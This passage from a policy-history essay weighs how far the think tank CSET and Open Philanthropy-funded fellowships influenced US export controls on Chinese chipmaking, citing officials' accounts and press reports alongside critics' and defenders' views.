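Much of the policy was in place or under way before CSET could have affected it. American officials began pressing the Dutch over SMIC's EUV order in 2018. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, seven months before Khan's first chip memo. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also dates the shift in policy to 2018, before which American rules let companies across the supply chain sell China a wide range of products.

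Officials' own accounts mostly support this. Estevez described a "continuity of action" from the first Trump administration to Biden's. He credited Matthew Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, and people around him with stopping the EUV sales. Asked why controls were necessary, he talked about AI's military uses. After decades at the Pentagon, he wanted American forces to keep better technology than their enemies, a view he held without a think tank suggesting it.

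Some staff also stayed through the change of president. According to Just Security, Thomas Krueger was a director at the National Security Council from 2020 to 2022, where he advised on export controls and helped form policy on AI and semiconductor exports. The historian Chris Miller said on the Odd Lots podcast episode *What the US Just Did to China's Semiconductor Industry* that the thinking behind the controls had developed over about a decade. He attributed it more to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and successive National Security Councils than to any president.

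Even CSET's central idea appeared elsewhere. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, discussed restricting tools so that China would keep relying on imported chips. He called this a "jet-engine strategy" because it targets tools and subsystems rather than the final product. He may have taken the idea from CSET's papers, or both may have drawn on older practice in other industries.

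The chip shortage and the fear of a war over Taiwan do less to explain the October 2022 export controls. Both were good reasons to build fabs in the United States, and they help explain why Congress subsidized some in 2022, but neither was a reason to stop a Chinese company from buying an AI chip. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* notes that the controls came soon after the subsidies passed, but the two policies had different purposes.

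The rival explanation accounts least well for the form of the 2022 controls. Earlier measures mostly singled out companies such as Huawei and SMIC, or one type of machine. The October rule covered all of China and focused on chips for training AI, and it came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. A speaker in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* pointed out that people inside the AI labs expected more computing power to keep producing stronger systems, but not everyone outside them shared that belief. CSET had been arguing since 2020 that computing power was important, and former CSET people were in the office that pushed hardest for the controls.

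But CSET wasn't the only possible source of that belief. The CSIS post credits the Defense Department and OpenAI for the point that computing power drives progress in AI. The focus on AI chips also produced the part of the rule that departed furthest from CSET's advice. The research may have convinced officials that these chips mattered, but not that China should keep buying them.

The officials' accounts also have biases. Calling the controls a continuation of earlier policy makes them look bipartisan, and a former official has little to gain from crediting a think tank. Reporters may be drawn to a story about bold outsiders. With both biases taken into account, the United States would probably have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking without CSET, though perhaps later or through more bans on individual companies.

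### Did the standing pass to the funders?

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described a network of organizations and staff funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2022 the foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first Horizon fellows. Fellows worked in several government departments, at think tanks including RAND and CSET, and in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping to lead the Senate's work on AI legislation.

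Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND two grants in 2023, $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. That April, Jeff Alstott of RAND, who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, circulated a proposal to require licenses for advanced AI. Alstott said about 40 congressional staffers had received it, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the proposal wasn't final.

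All this shows that the funder had good access to policymakers, but not that the chip reports produced it. The article is mostly about AI licensing and extinction risk and doesn't cover export controls on chips. Matheny's credentials also predate CSET, and Open Philanthropy chose him partly because of them.

The best-documented link from CSET to a later program is Zwetsloot. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said he had got to know Open Philanthropy because it was CSET's main funder. While recruiting for CSET, he had found that people with technical knowledge often lacked policy experience and were risky to hire. He started the fellowship to address this, and Open Philanthropy incubated it. CSET therefore helped its funder reach more of Washington, but this came from Zwetsloot's experience with hiring rather than from CSET's research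 on lithography.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) made a more direct connection to chips, finding that one Horizon fellow had supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another fellow, at the Commerce bureau that runs the controls, had studied whether they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. That project is a clear case of an AI-risk concern reaching the export-control agency, though it doesn't show that the concern shaped any rule.

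The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American customers priority for top chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The newspaper's strongest evidence is Matheny's remark at an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". He was in a position to know, but as the head of a research organization he also had good reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, and he was talking about RAND's work, not CSET's.

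The people and organizations named have replied to these accounts:

- Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said many of its grantees don't share its concerns about catastrophic risk, and denied that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees.
- Zwetsloot said Horizon doesn't pursue particular policies or screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. He told the Chronicle that it turns down donors who want specific policy outcomes.
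- CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.
- RAND said its rules stop funders from influencing its analysis.
- CNAS, which has also received Open Philanthropy grants, said it takes no institutional positions on policy.

Politico found an August 2022 description of the fellowship that complicates Horizon's reply. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

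There is little sign that the funders' concern about accidents shaped the chip controls. Khan had proposed monitoring AI chips partly to discourage unsafe development. The commission proposed similar reports, but it wanted to stop American chips from being used for mass surveillance and other human-rights abuses. It also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as wanting "as large of a lead as possible". That goal resembles the focus on superiority that Open Philanthropy had worried about in 2019.

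The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 may match the funders' concerns more closely. According to Estevez, countries and companies that wanted very large numbers of chips would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical protection and remote access. These measures could have made powerful AI harder to steal or misuse, but they would not have addressed a developer's own carelessness. The Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

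### Critics and defenders

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network's concern with speculative harms would lead to inappropriate policies. She worried about bias, misinformation and privacy in systems people already use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation, so a focus on distant risks could crowd out everything else.

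This worry is reasonable in the debate over AI licensing, but it fits the chip papers poorly because they are mostly about machines, market shares and military rivals. Someone could read most of them without learning that their funder worried about human extinction. An indirect connection is more likely. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to the Senate about AI's long-term risks, and his audience may have taken him more seriously because CSET already had a good reputation on other subjects.

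Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that chip controls made the rivalry with China worse. They usually blame the controls rather than CSET. Reinsch and colleagues wrote that broad American controls had "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back a "fool's errand", though her department issued the rules. The complaint applies to CSET to the extent that its papers made such controls look practical and affordable.

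Estevez answered that China had been heading for self-sufficiency anyway. Chhabra argued similarly in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, tracing China's determination to the first Trump administration's actions against ZTE and Huawei. That shifts the blame to earlier controls, so it is a weak defense of controls in general. Estevez also conceded that China had learned "the playbook of chokepoints" by watching the United States. If CSET made that approach more respectable in Washington, it may share some responsibility for a more dangerous contest, the sort of harm its funder had feared.

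CSET's defenders have a good case that somebody needed to do this work. NSCAI found that the departments in charge of export controls were short of technical experts. The Commerce Department's advisory committee of about 20 outside specialists on emerging technologies did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020, while Washington was pressing the Dutch over EUV and blacklisting Huawei. Zwetsloot would like the government to have its own experts and has said that fellowships are not a long-term solution.

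Outside funding for fellows can fill a gap, but it still deserves scrutiny. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was funding the fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight went further and said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Lazzaro noted that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, over 20 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first fellows. But a fellow who works in a senator's office may have influence out of proportion to their salary.

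The shortage of experts also made any mistakes in outside research harder to catch. Ten months after his 2019 memo, Khan himself clarified its misleading line about immersion machines.
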